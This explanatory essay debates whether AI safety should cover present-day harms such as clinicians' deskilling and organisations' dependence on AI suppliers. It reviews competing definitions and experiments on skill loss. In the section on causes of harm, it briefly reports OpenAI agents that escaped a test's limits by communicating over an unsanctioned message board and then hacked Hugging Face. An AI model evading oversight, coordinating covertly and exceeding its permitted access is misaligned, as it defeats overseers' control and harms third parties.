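# Should AI safety cover present-day harms? The case of deskilling and institutional dependence

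## The dispute over what AI safety covers

AI safety is a field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm. Most people who work in it would accept that description but disagree about which harms it covers. Some include the harm that AI systems already do in clinics, schools and offices. Others reserve the term for disasters that more capable systems might cause, up to human extinction. This matters because, as the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*, the boundaries of a discipline shape what its researchers read, whom they work with, and which of them governments listen to when making policy.

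The loss of human skill and the dependence of institutions on AI are awkward cases for the field because both can happen while the AI does exactly what its makers intended. A doctor might, for example, spend some months using an AI tool that marks possible precancerous growths during colonoscopies. If the hospital then switches the tool off, the doctor may find fewer growths than before it arrived, a pattern that researchers have reported from real clinics. Later patients are then worse off even though the software never malfunctioned.

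Or suppose an insurance office has handed the reading and sorting of claims to an AI supplier, and the supplier's service goes down. The staff who used to sort claims by hand have left, nobody has updated the written procedures in years, and customers are waiting for money they are owed. Real outages have stopped offices from working. In November 2026 a failure at Microsoft paralysed government offices, traders and businesses around the world, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Says Making Progress Fixing One of Its Longest Outages* (2026). It mainly affected ordinary office software, but business users also lost the AI assistant Copilot, according to Owens (2026) in *Microsoft email, teams goes out globally puts cloud concentration risk back on brokers' radar*. A newsletter item, The Business Index's *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026), describes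 a closer case. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed on the same day because their makers shared cloud infrastructure, so a firm that kept one of them as a backup for another could have lost both.

Someone who calls these safety problems can point to a missed cancer and an unpaid claim, neither of which would have happened without an AI system. Engineers in older industries would find the doctor's case familiar, since researchers in safety science, the discipline behind the safety standards for cars and industrial equipment, already study how a badly designed cockpit display wears down a pilot's attention. Someone who rejects the label would answer that the AI worked. On this view, the hospital has a training problem and the insurer has a purchasing problem. Both have managers and regulators responsible for handling such problems, so AI safety, a small field with an urgent task of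 its own, should leave the work to them.

### Terms

*Deskilling* is the partial loss of a skill because an AI system now does the work that kept a person in practice. The doctor is an example. A trainee who has only ever worked with the aid switched on has no earlier skill to lose, but may experience *never-skilling*, the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. Both are easy to miss while the aid is running because they show up in *unassisted performance*, meaning how well a person does the task without the AI system. A hospital that counts only growths found with the aid on will not detect a fall in unassisted performance.

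People lose practice because they hand work over. *Cognitive offloading* is the use of an outside tool, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work of a task. Most of it does no harm. *Over-reliance* means depending on an AI system more than its reliability or one's own interests warrant. A student who lets a flawless system write every essay is over-relying on it, even though the system is reliable, because the essays were meant to teach the student to write. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) trace deskilling to over-reliance together with overconfidence, by which they mean excessive trust in the system.

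*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. It can occur without any loss of skill. A skilled doctor may accept a negative screening result despite seeing signs that it is wrong. A deskilled doctor may distrust the machine but be unable to manage without it.

The insurer suffers from *institutional dependence*, which means that if an AI system fails or its supplier withdraws it, the organisation can neither do its work acceptably nor change supplier at a bearable cost. The insurer lacks *fallback capacity*, the staff, skills, records and procedures that let an organisation carry on without the AI system. An organisation can lose fallback capacity through deskilling, but it can also lose it while its remaining employees are as able as ever, if too few of them remain or if only the supplier's software can open its records.

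A *present-day harm* is harm done by AI systems already in use, not harm people expect from more capable future systems. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, including extinction and permanent loss of human control. The first term is about timing and the second is about scale, so they are not opposites, although people in this dispute often use them that way.

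### How AI comes to do harm

Sorting harms by cause helps to place the two cases. Some harms come from using the wrong system, or from using a system in the wrong setting. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, give the example of an American health system's algorithm meant to direct care to the patients who needed it most. It used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for need, and because less money had historically been spent on Black patients, it discriminated against them.

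Other harm comes from poor governance, where no one checks the AI's output, no one is accountable for it, or the people it affects cannot appeal. Brauner and Chan give the example of the Dutch tax authority, which falsely accused families of fraud based on AI-generated risk profiles and demanded large repayments, pushing tens of thousands of families into poverty.

The line between these two is blurry. Brauner and Chan themselves treat the health algorithm as a sign that nobody knows how to design AI systems that reliably behave as intended. That is a technical diagnosis, and the same problem worries people who fear extinction. A hospital administrator might give the simpler explanation that someone chose a bad measure and nobody checked it.

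Malicious use requires someone who intends to do damage. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry. The attack had forced services offline the week before (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

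Loss of control occurs when an AI system itself acts outside the limits that people set for it. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes this as a risk "where autonomous AI systems evade human oversight". *Human oversight* means people checking what an AI system does, with the power and competence to correct or stop it. A small-scale instance occurred in July 2026. Several OpenAI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got past the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board and then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the minister for AI, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked what the incident meant for Britain's safety rules. Arguments that set future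 risks against present ones can therefore no longer treat loss of control as only a future risk.

Deskilling and institutional dependence are mostly failures of governance, and they can happen without an attacker or a runaway system. The hospital did not measure how its doctors performed without the aid, and the insurer did not maintain its fallback capacity. Sometimes these harms come from misapplication, as when a school puts a writing assistant into a course meant to teach writing. They can also make the other kinds of harm worse. If an attacker takes the supplier offline, how long the claims office stays shut depends on what its staff can still do by hand.

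### How the boundary moved

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set much of the field's early technical agenda. It was about accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because the quickest route runs through it, or a system finding a way to score well without doing its task. In the passage that Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote, the paper's concern is harmful behaviour arising from "poor design of real-world AI systems". That wording fits the health algorithm well but not the case of the deskilled doctor, because the doctor's aid was well designed and behaved as it should.

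Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that concern about catastrophe is also as old as the phrase "AI safety". They cite the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early and influential organisation that urged work on aligning future systems before they could come into catastrophic conflict with human aims.

This concern reached a wide public in May 2023, when more than 100 AI professors, along with other scholars and company executives, signed a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brauner and Chan, who helped draft the statement and gather signatures, report that the most common objection they heard was that it distracted from harms AI was already doing. They replied that the two problems have common causes in unreliable design and in competition that rewards firms for deploying systems before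 checking them properly, though they granted that the problems sometimes require different work.

In November 2023 the British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. It also set up an AI Safety Institute that year. The Independent later reported that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, gave the institute a remit covering everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". The institute never gave these risks equal weight. Meyer (2025), writing in Fortune, describes it as aimed at chemical and biological weapons and at loss of control over a superintelligent AI, with a partial focus on societal risks.

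On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In it, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the focus had been on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was among the outside experts who criticised the change in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He still included loss of control among the risks,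 writing that they might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

The AI Security Institute took up over-reliance after dropping bias. Its *Our Research Agenda*, written under the new name, sets out six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science (research that could serve peaceful or harmful ends), criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and "societal resilience". Work on societal resilience, which was new for 2025, is meant to track developments including "widespread human overreliance on AI systems" and the danger to critical national infrastructure from AI embedded in core systems. Neither deskilling nor fallback capacity appears by name in that list, but it would cover the imaginary claims office, or at least a power company in the same position.

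At the end of 2026 the institute is part of the Cabinet Office. Societal resilience was still among its listed research areas in the middle of the year, but most of its visible work is on other subjects. According to the Cabinet Office, it is evaluating the latest generation of advanced models and working with the National Cyber Security Centre on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The letter that Burnham read from on 30 November was about control of AI. The institute believed, while "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes the institute as a security research body whose work centres on testing models before release, with no legal power to make companies hand them over. Because these models have no users yet, the tests cannot show which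 skills a hospital's doctors will have lost after a year of using one.

Researchers have meanwhile come to use the word "safety" more broadly. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) start from its usual meaning in safety science, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They find that in discussions of AI the word now also covers systemic injustice, existential risk and milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing. On their account, extinction and bias are both recent additions to the concept.

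This growth has included little work on deskilling, at least in technical research. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for keywords. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with threats to cognitive or mental health, and the search found none on deskilling. A keyword search misses work that uses other words, and research on how people use machines often appears at other conferences, but differences in wording alone can't explain so wide a gap.

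### The positions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the most inclusive position, the *broad conception*, which counts any research aimed at reducing harm from AI as AI safety. It covers research on deskilling and institutional dependence, as well as on bias, loss of privacy, economic harm and extinction.

A middle group would include some present-day harms, but its members choose them in different ways. Chalkidis and Søgaard want to add deskilling and addiction to the harms that developers already work on, such as hate speech and help with weapons. Others see AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and would include a harm if engineers can identify the hazard, estimate the risk and reduce it.

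The *catastrophic conception* holds that AI safety is wholly or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. People who hold it can regard a missed cancer as serious, but they think it belongs to medicine or another field with the means to deal with it. They might still care about deskilling if it made a catastrophe more likely, for instance by leaving too few people able to tell when an AI system has gone wrong.

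## Does safety mean preventing every harm from AI?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who defend the broad conception, which they call the Safety Conception, think AI safety should cover present-day harms such as deskilling. On their view, whether research counts as safety research depends on its aim. The AI need not malfunction, and the harm need not be large. For example, a project that used hospital records to study how doctors can stay competent without an AI aid would count, while one that used the same records only to make screening cheaper would not.

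Many researchers would probably accept that definition but work as if it were false. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe this mismatch using a philosophical distinction between a group's *manifest* concept, which its members believe they are using, and its *operative* concept, which guides how they apply the word. One of their examples is the Wikipedia article on AI safety, which defined the field in terms of accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then added that the field was particularly concerned with existential risk. They want the operative concept to become as broad as the manifest one.

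### The argument for the broad conception

Besides the catastrophic conception, Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider a rival they call the Engineering Conception, on which AI safety is a branch of safety engineering. They treat this as a claim about method, because if it meant only that both fields try to prevent harm, it would add nothing to the broad conception. Work then counts as AI safety to the extent that it uses the distinctive methods of safety engineering. A licensing scheme for large models would fall outside the field, and so would a philosophical argument that intelligent agents tend to seek power, even if the argument helped to prevent a great deal of harm.

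They choose among the three by asking which concept of AI safety would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They want the concept to explain what unites the research people already regard as central to the field, and to help reduce harm from AI.

They find the catastrophic conception too narrow to explain what unites the field. Most of the field's technical work consists of experiments on existing models, and topics such as interpretability (finding out how a model turns inputs into outputs) have no special connection with catastrophe. Harms of very different sizes can also share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained such things. A definition that covered only the bomb instructions would hide this connection. They also reject anything wider than the broad conception, because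 a field that included research with no bearing on harm would have little to unify it.

This works well for hate speech but not for the doctor whose detection rate falls once the hospital switches the aid off. That decline comes from months without practice, and nobody would find that cause by studying the aid's training data or inner workings. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's survey of the field does include "autonomy harms", which occur when users come to rely too much on models, but they have not shown that these harms share a mechanism with the field's central problems. Human oversight is a more promising place to look for one, because many safety methods assume a person who can judge what an AI system has produced.

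Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities to test which conception of AI safety would do most to reduce harm. The first adopts the broad conception, ranks projects by how much harm each can be expected to prevent, and chooses experts to advise governments based on their knowledge of preventing harm. The second does the same but considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. The third considers any harm, but only projects that use engineering methods. They conclude that the broad community would prevent the most harm, because the other two exclude some good projects and knowledgeable people without considering their merits.

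They argue that work on catastrophe would lose only its automatic priority in the broad community, because the community would still rank it first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives, and otherwise it should not have come first. They suspect that it doesn't prevent more harm, but offer no estimate.

### Would a real field rank projects by merit?

The comparison is less informative than it looks because it assumes that both communities rank projects perfectly. A community that may choose any project can choose everything a restricted community can, so under that assumption it can never do worse. By the same reasoning, a hospital without departments would beat one with them, provided that somebody always sent each patient to the right doctor. The conclusion depends almost entirely on perfect ranking, and the definition settles only which projects are eligible.

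Chalkidis and Søgaard give five reasons why companies and academics work on some AI harms and neglect others. Companies deal with certain harms because the law requires it, and with others because doing so earns customers' trust. Some harms are easy to identify because they appear in a single text or image. Researchers need results they can publish soon, and universities tend to follow the industry's lead. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that the list rests heavily on their own perception, but it is plausible, and none of the five reasons concerns how much harm a project would prevent. Deskilling is hard to detect and slow to study because it develops over months and shows up in a person's work rather than in a model's output.

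Chalkidis and Søgaard's search of conference papers found none on deskilling. Yet the same conferences publish a good deal on hate speech and factual errors, which the two count as safety research, so researchers there were evidently not working only on catastrophe. This suggests that a wider definition of safety may not be enough to get deskilling studied.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. People naturally write papers with others in their own specialty, so this does not prove that they misjudge work outside it. But it is hard to compare safety and ethics projects fairly when most researchers seldom work with those on the other side.

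A defender of the broad conception can fairly answer that a field devoted to catastrophe would be just as imperfect. Which of the two fields would prevent more harm is then an empirical question, and the thought experiment can't settle it. The thought experiment also leaves out neighbouring fields. If medical educators already study how doctors lose skills, patients lose less than the comparison implies when AI safety researchers ignore the subject.

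Harding and Kirk-Giannini have other arguments that don't depend on perfect ranking. Two teams could run the same experiments on a present-day model, and under the catastrophic conception only the team that tied its results to future systems would be doing AI safety. To make that link, researchers must assume that findings about today's models will hold for later ones, and those who already accept the catastrophic outlook are the most likely to state that assumption. A study of doctors and their screening aid could qualify as AI safety, with no change to its data, by adding a paragraph about the people who will supervise advanced AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also warn that companies could talk about remote catastrophes while resisting effective regulation, a practice known as safety-washing.

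### Power and legitimacy

The broad conception also has limits, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite to defend it against the charge of triviality. Questions about power and legitimacy, such as who may make a decision and by what right, are not naturally described in terms of harm reduction. Justice for people whom AI has already harmed and work on how AI could help people flourish are also separate goals. They add that safety research generally assumes that an outcome is harmful and that someone could measure whether it has occurred.

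Institutional dependence falls on both sides of this line. Suppose the insurer's supplier never has an outage but knows the insurer can't leave. The supplier can raise its prices or change how it sorts claims, and the insurer has to accept this. If the customer is a benefits office, a private company may shape decisions about citizens that no minister really controls. People may object because the wrong party is in charge, even if nobody is worse off in a given year.

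Harding and Kirk-Giannini are not entirely consistent about such cases. They list private concentration of power among the subjects that clearly belong to AI safety under their definition, yet later treat questions of power as largely separate from harm reduction. The most charitable reading is probably that AI safety covers the harmful effects of concentrated power but not its legitimacy. A study of how long a benefits office would take to recover from an outage would then be safety research, while whether the office may hand its judgement to a supplier at all would be a question for lawyers and political philosophers. One team could work on both, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to several disciplines. But even the most inclusive definition of AI safety covers only part of institutional dependence.

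The broad conception of safety assumes that everyone agrees on what is harmful, but people can disagree about deskilling. If the aid never fails and the hospital never switches it off, some people will say that the doctor has lost nothing worth keeping. The broad conception cannot settle that disagreement, because we have to decide whether deskilling is a harm before we can use the conception to classify research on it.

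### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli take a more historical approach. They borrow the idea of *concept creep* from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who used it in 2016 for the gradual widening of concepts related to harm. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant intentional, repeated aggression among children, directed at someone with less power. The word later came to cover new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague or intimidating someone online, and milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts. Haslam calls the first change horizontal creep and the second vertical creep.

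Fearnley and Habli measure creep in AI safety against a definition from safety science, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. In that definition, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. The level of risk considered acceptable varies by industry and involves value judgements. Fearnley and Habli say that safety science has other definitions, and starting from a different one would change what counts as creep.

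They don't place deskilling on this map, but doing so is fairly easy. A doctor who misses a growth for lack of practice is like a pilot distracted by a bad cockpit display, since both can lead to bodily harm, so the concept of safety doesn't have to stretch to include the doctor. It would have to stretch to include a student who never learns to write, because the student suffers no injury. The insurer's case would also stretch it, because harm to property traditionally means loss of or damage to things such as equipment and infrastructure, and a late payment is neither. A power company that could not run its grid after its AI system failed would fit the old definition.

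Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the widening is good or bad on balance. They see a benefit in managing risk by looking at how different harms interact. They also think the widening could improve *safety cases*, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A developer who can no longer assume that "harm" means physical injury has to state which harms the safety case covers and why. For the colonoscopy aid, those harms might include a decline in doctors' performance when they work without it.

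Defining AI safety broadly can lead to overload, vagueness and quarrels within the field. After the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". In *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024), the journalist Reed Albergotti asked readers to imagine that the US agency responsible for physical safety at work also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. No single agency or profession could manage all that, and he feared that contentious subjects would draw the rest into political fights. Deskilling seems less likely to cause such fights than his main example, the ethnic diversity of AI-generated images.

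Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an organisation long concerned with existential risk, told Albergotti that people should be more precise about their concerns, and that someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes. This is good advice for deskilling, because a hospital can work out what to measure from the claim that doctors find fewer growths after months with the aid, but not from the claim that the aid is unsafe. But precise terms will not settle which institute or grant programme takes on a problem, since many of these bodies have "safety" in their titles or mandates. The US AI Safety Institute, which was new when Albergotti wrote, had a mandate that ranged from nuclear weapons to workforce skills.

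### Admitting psychological harm only

In the draft paper *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns, Habli and colleagues (2025) propose extending AI safety from physical harm to psychological harm, but not to systemic harms, meaning widespread damage to communities or social structures. They would leave those to the wider field of ethical AI.

Their main reason is practical. Safety engineers have to identify a risk, analyse it and judge whether it is acceptable. Systemic harms develop slowly and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so an engineer can't detect them by testing a model's outputs. Psychological harm is more manageable because researchers can already assess distress. Social media regulation also provides a legal precedent, since Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological".

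They show how this might work with a *bow-tie diagram*. The analyst writes an unwanted event in the middle, such as a chatbot producing abusive text, with possible causes on the left and consequences on the right. Measures that could prevent the event, such as more testing before release, go between the causes and the event. Measures that would limit the damage, such as a cap on how much a user can interact with the chatbot, go between the event and its consequences.

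One of their examples comes close to deskilling. Dora is an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. According to a study of its benefits and risks, clinicians might burn out sooner if Dora took all the easy cases and left them only the hard ones. Dora could then do harm while working as intended, by changing which tasks are left for people. Doctors who use a screening aid may lose skill in much the same way.

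It is unclear whether the proposal covers deskilling itself. Fearnley and colleagues name "cognitive atrophy" among the psychological harms that safety assessments could identify, but they define psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress. A deskilled doctor may feel no distress, and may not even notice the change. Fearnley and colleagues could widen the definition to count the loss of a mental ability as a harm in itself, but they would then need some limit, because a driver who can no longer find the way without satellite navigation has also lost an ability.

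The case against including systemic harms may not last either, because it depends on the limits of present methods. Safety assessments once left out environmental damage but later included it, with help from outside specialists. Fearnley and colleagues themselves cite this change as a model for adding psychological harm. Like AI's effects on institutions, pollution can build up slowly and depend on politics and economics. If engineers learned to assess pollution, they might learn to assess some of those effects too.

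### What researchers have published as AI safety

Both sides appeal to the term's history. Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade "AI safety" was an informal term used by a small group worried about catastrophe. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told him that the term had always been broad and that the British government had tried to narrow it.

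In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed what safety researchers had published. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search returned 2,666 papers, and they found another 117 by following citations from eleven influential works. After reading titles and abstracts, and then full texts, they kept 383.

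They sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group covered noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails because some of its training data is mislabelled. The next six, from most to least common, were poor monitoring, misunderstood requirements, weak control over a system's behaviour, unsafe exploration by systems that learn through trial and error, adversarial attacks, and conditions that change over time. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour, such as a system that modifies itself or resists correction, and included some papers on existential risk. In a later article, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), Kasirzadeh reports that only a very small fraction of the 383 papers dealt explicitly with extinction. About two-thirds of the 383 proposed or tested ways of reducing a risk.

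This is good evidence against the idea that published safety research was mainly about extinction, at least up to late 2023. It gives less support to the broad conception. Nearly all of the eight common risk types are faults in a technical system, as the engineering conception would lead one to expect, and none of them is deskilling or institutional dependence. The method accounts for some of this. The search term "robust" brings in a lot of statistical work on noisy data. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also left out papers confined to a single application, which could exclude a study of colonoscopy. They acknowledge that they did not cover online forums or most unreviewed papers, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place.

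A larger study by the same researchers, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), gives a different impression. It compared 1,770 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, which combined the original 383 with work from 35 laboratories and from individual researchers. In this sample, safety research mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities, while ethics research dealt with injustice and tangible harm. The two overlapped on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. Safety research looks more concerned with the future when the sample includes organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and OpenAI. Counting papers requires deciding where to look for them, so a count can't settle where the field's boundary lies.

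Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also warn against what they call compartmentalised coexistence, where safety and ethics researchers divide up the topics and neglect problems on the border between their fields. Deskilling could easily be one of those problems, because it is neither an injustice in the usual sense nor a dangerous capability of a model.

Kasirzadeh uses the review to argue that AI safety should follow the example of aviation, nuclear power and medicines. Some people object that fixes for present systems will not scale to superintelligent ones. She answers that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict standards through decades of learning from failures. This argument is persuasive for harms like deskilling, where a hospital can measure what went wrong and change its practice, but much less so for extinction, since nobody would be left to learn from the failure.

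### The two cases under each definition

We can compare the definitions by applying them to the same two cases. In the first, a doctor uses the aid for six months, the hospital turns it off, and the doctor misses a cancer that they would have found before the aid arrived. In the second, an insurer's AI supplier has a week-long outage, and customers wait for their money because no one in the office can sort claims by hand anymore.

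The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. A glossary entry does not fully describe what a report covers, but this definition reflects a common way of thinking about safety and has some surprising implications.

| Definition | The doctor | The insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Broad conception | Included | Included for the unpaid claims, but not for the question of who should hold power |
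| Catastrophic conception | Excluded, unless deskilling makes a catastrophe more likely | Excluded, unless dependence makes a catastrophe more likely |
| Engineering conception | Included | Included |
| Safety-science baseline | Included because a patient comes to harm | Excluded |
| Physical and psychological harm | Included because a patient comes to harm; the doctor's own loss is doubtful | Included only for the customers' distress |
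| Misuse or malfunction | Excluded | Included for the outage |

The safety-science baseline and the glossary definition classify both cases in opposite ways. The baseline depends on the kind of harm, so it includes a missed cancer but not a late payment. The glossary definition depends on how the harm came about. It excludes the doctor's case, because the aid worked properly and nobody misused it, but includes the insurer's, because the system stopped working. If the supplier had instead withdrawn the product for commercial reasons, the insurer would be in the same trouble, but the glossary definition would exclude its case too because nothing would have malfunctioned.

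The engineering conception covers the insurer's case because the usual methods fit the problem well. An analyst could draw a bow-tie diagram with the outage in the middle, a failure at a shared cloud provider among the causes, and unpaid claims among the consequences. Fallback capacity would be one measure to limit the damage. The insurer could estimate the risk by measuring how many claims its staff can process in a day without the AI.

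Some of these verdicts change with the details. If the doctor never misses a cancer, the baseline gives no reason to call the lost skill a harm, though an engineer could still treat it as a hazard. If the case is instead about a student who never learned to write, only the broad conception clearly applies, provided someone can show that the student is worse off.

An outage would do far more damage if most insurers in a country, and not only this one, depended on the same supplier. Fearnley and colleagues would then have more reason to call the harm systemic and leave it to ethics, but someone who holds the catastrophic conception would have more reason to include it in AI safety.

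## How AI use erodes skill, and what the experiments show

Deskilling among doctors is a problem for AI safety, on any definition, only if using AI makes doctors worse at their work. Good evidence shows that learners who let an AI system do the work learn less. The evidence that experts lose skills they already have is much weaker and comes mainly from colonoscopy, where a Polish study found a large drop in unassisted performance and a Norwegian study found none.

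### How the loss happens

People lose practice gradually. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, points out that each decision to hand a task to AI can be reasonable, even efficient, and that the damage comes from many such decisions added together.

People who hand a task to AI also lose the chance to learn from their own mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those without it ran into more errors, some of which involved concepts tested in a later quiz. Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, suggests that these programmers became better at finding errors because they had to fix their own. Psychologists have long known that people often retain more from practice that feels harder, and they call the obstacles involved *desirable difficulties*. In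 *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) reasons that an assistant that removes this effort by default would also remove the chance to learn.

People may also stop trying. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggests two reasons. First, people get used to AI finishing a task in seconds, so doing the same task alone feels like more work than it once did, and they are more tempted to hand over the next one. Second, people who never struggle through a problem alone don't find out what they are capable of, and may give up on things they could have done. Both reasons are hypotheses, because the experiments measured how often people gave up but didn't test why.

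This loss of skill may not show while people are using the tool. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, had 54 computer science students build a small web game with AI help. Some used an agent that edited their code for them, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Among the chatbot users, those who already knew more web programming built better games, but nearly all the agent users did well regardless of prior knowledge. However, the agent users did much worse on questions about the code they had just handed in, and those who had known least did worst. A teacher who marked only the agent users' games could not have told who understood their code. The agent users reported understanding less, but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy.

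Fan distinguishes between *Y*, what a person produces with the tool, and ΔK = K₁ − K₀, the change in what they can do without it, where K₀ and K₁ are their unassisted performance before and after a period of use. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, which contain a great deal of information about *Y* but none about ΔK. Measuring ΔK requires testing people without the tool, ideally both before and after the period of use.

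AI's effect on skill is easier to detect in experts than in learners. A doctor who has worked for twenty years has a record, so anyone who looks at their unassisted cases can see a decline. *AI as Teammate* calls deskilling the most detectable kind of loss for that reason, and the simplest to treat in principle, by bringing back the practice. A trainee has no such record, and their unassisted score may even rise, though by less than it would have without AI. Never-skilling can therefore be detected only by comparing trainees who used AI with similar trainees who didn't. For this reason, research on learners consists largely of randomised experiments, while research on experts relies on comparing the same people at different times.

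### Fractions and reading

Liu and colleagues ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In the first, participants worked through fifteen fraction problems, and one group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. The researchers had given it the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They then removed the assistant without warning, and both groups did the last three problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group. They also skipped more of them (20% compared with 11%), although there was no penalty for wrong answers.

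That gap is probably too large. To remove people who couldn't do fractions at all, the researchers dropped anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. But such people in the AI group could pass that test by asking the AI. After this and an attention check, the AI group had lost about 3% of its participants and the control group 26%, so weaker participants probably stayed in the AI group and left the control group.

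Liu and colleagues designed the second experiment to avoid this flaw. Everyone first took a short test without help, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions these participants had already seen, and removed it at the same time as the AI. This time they excluded about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. The gap in the final problems shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, was not.

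The third experiment used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. After five questions with the AI, participants answered 76% of the next three correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% for people who had worked alone throughout. This experiment was the smallest of the three, with 168 people after exclusions, so the second experiment, which found a small effect, gives the most trustworthy estimate.

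How people used the AI seems to have affected their results. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the AI said they mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Another 37 people had the AI but reported not using it. They solved 89%, twelve points more than the control group, although both groups worked alone. So the people who chose different ways of using the AI must have differed in other respects too, even though they scored similarly on the three easy opening problems. Those differences may explain some of the poor performance of the people who asked for answers.

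Missed practice and lower effort are enough to explain the gap between the groups. The control group had just solved, or tried to solve, eleven or twelve problems by themselves, with the correct solution on screen after each mistake, while most of the AI group had been copying. This isn't deskilling in the full sense, since people don't forget school arithmetic in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues have shown that the first steps of the mechanism occur, and quickly, but they tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether it would grow with daily use.

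### Learners who skip the learning

Shen and Tamkin's experiment was closer to real work. Their 52 participants were mostly junior software engineers who used the programming language Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They coded for up to 35 minutes, some with an AI assistant and some by hand, and then all took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, and the group that coded by hand averaged 67%. The AI group learned much less and finished only about two minutes sooner, a time difference small enough to be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill people need to check what an AI system has written.

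The researchers used screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they had worked. The four people who delegated everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while the two who let the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. Because the groups were tiny and the participants had in effect chosen their own, these results can suggest an explanation but can't test it.

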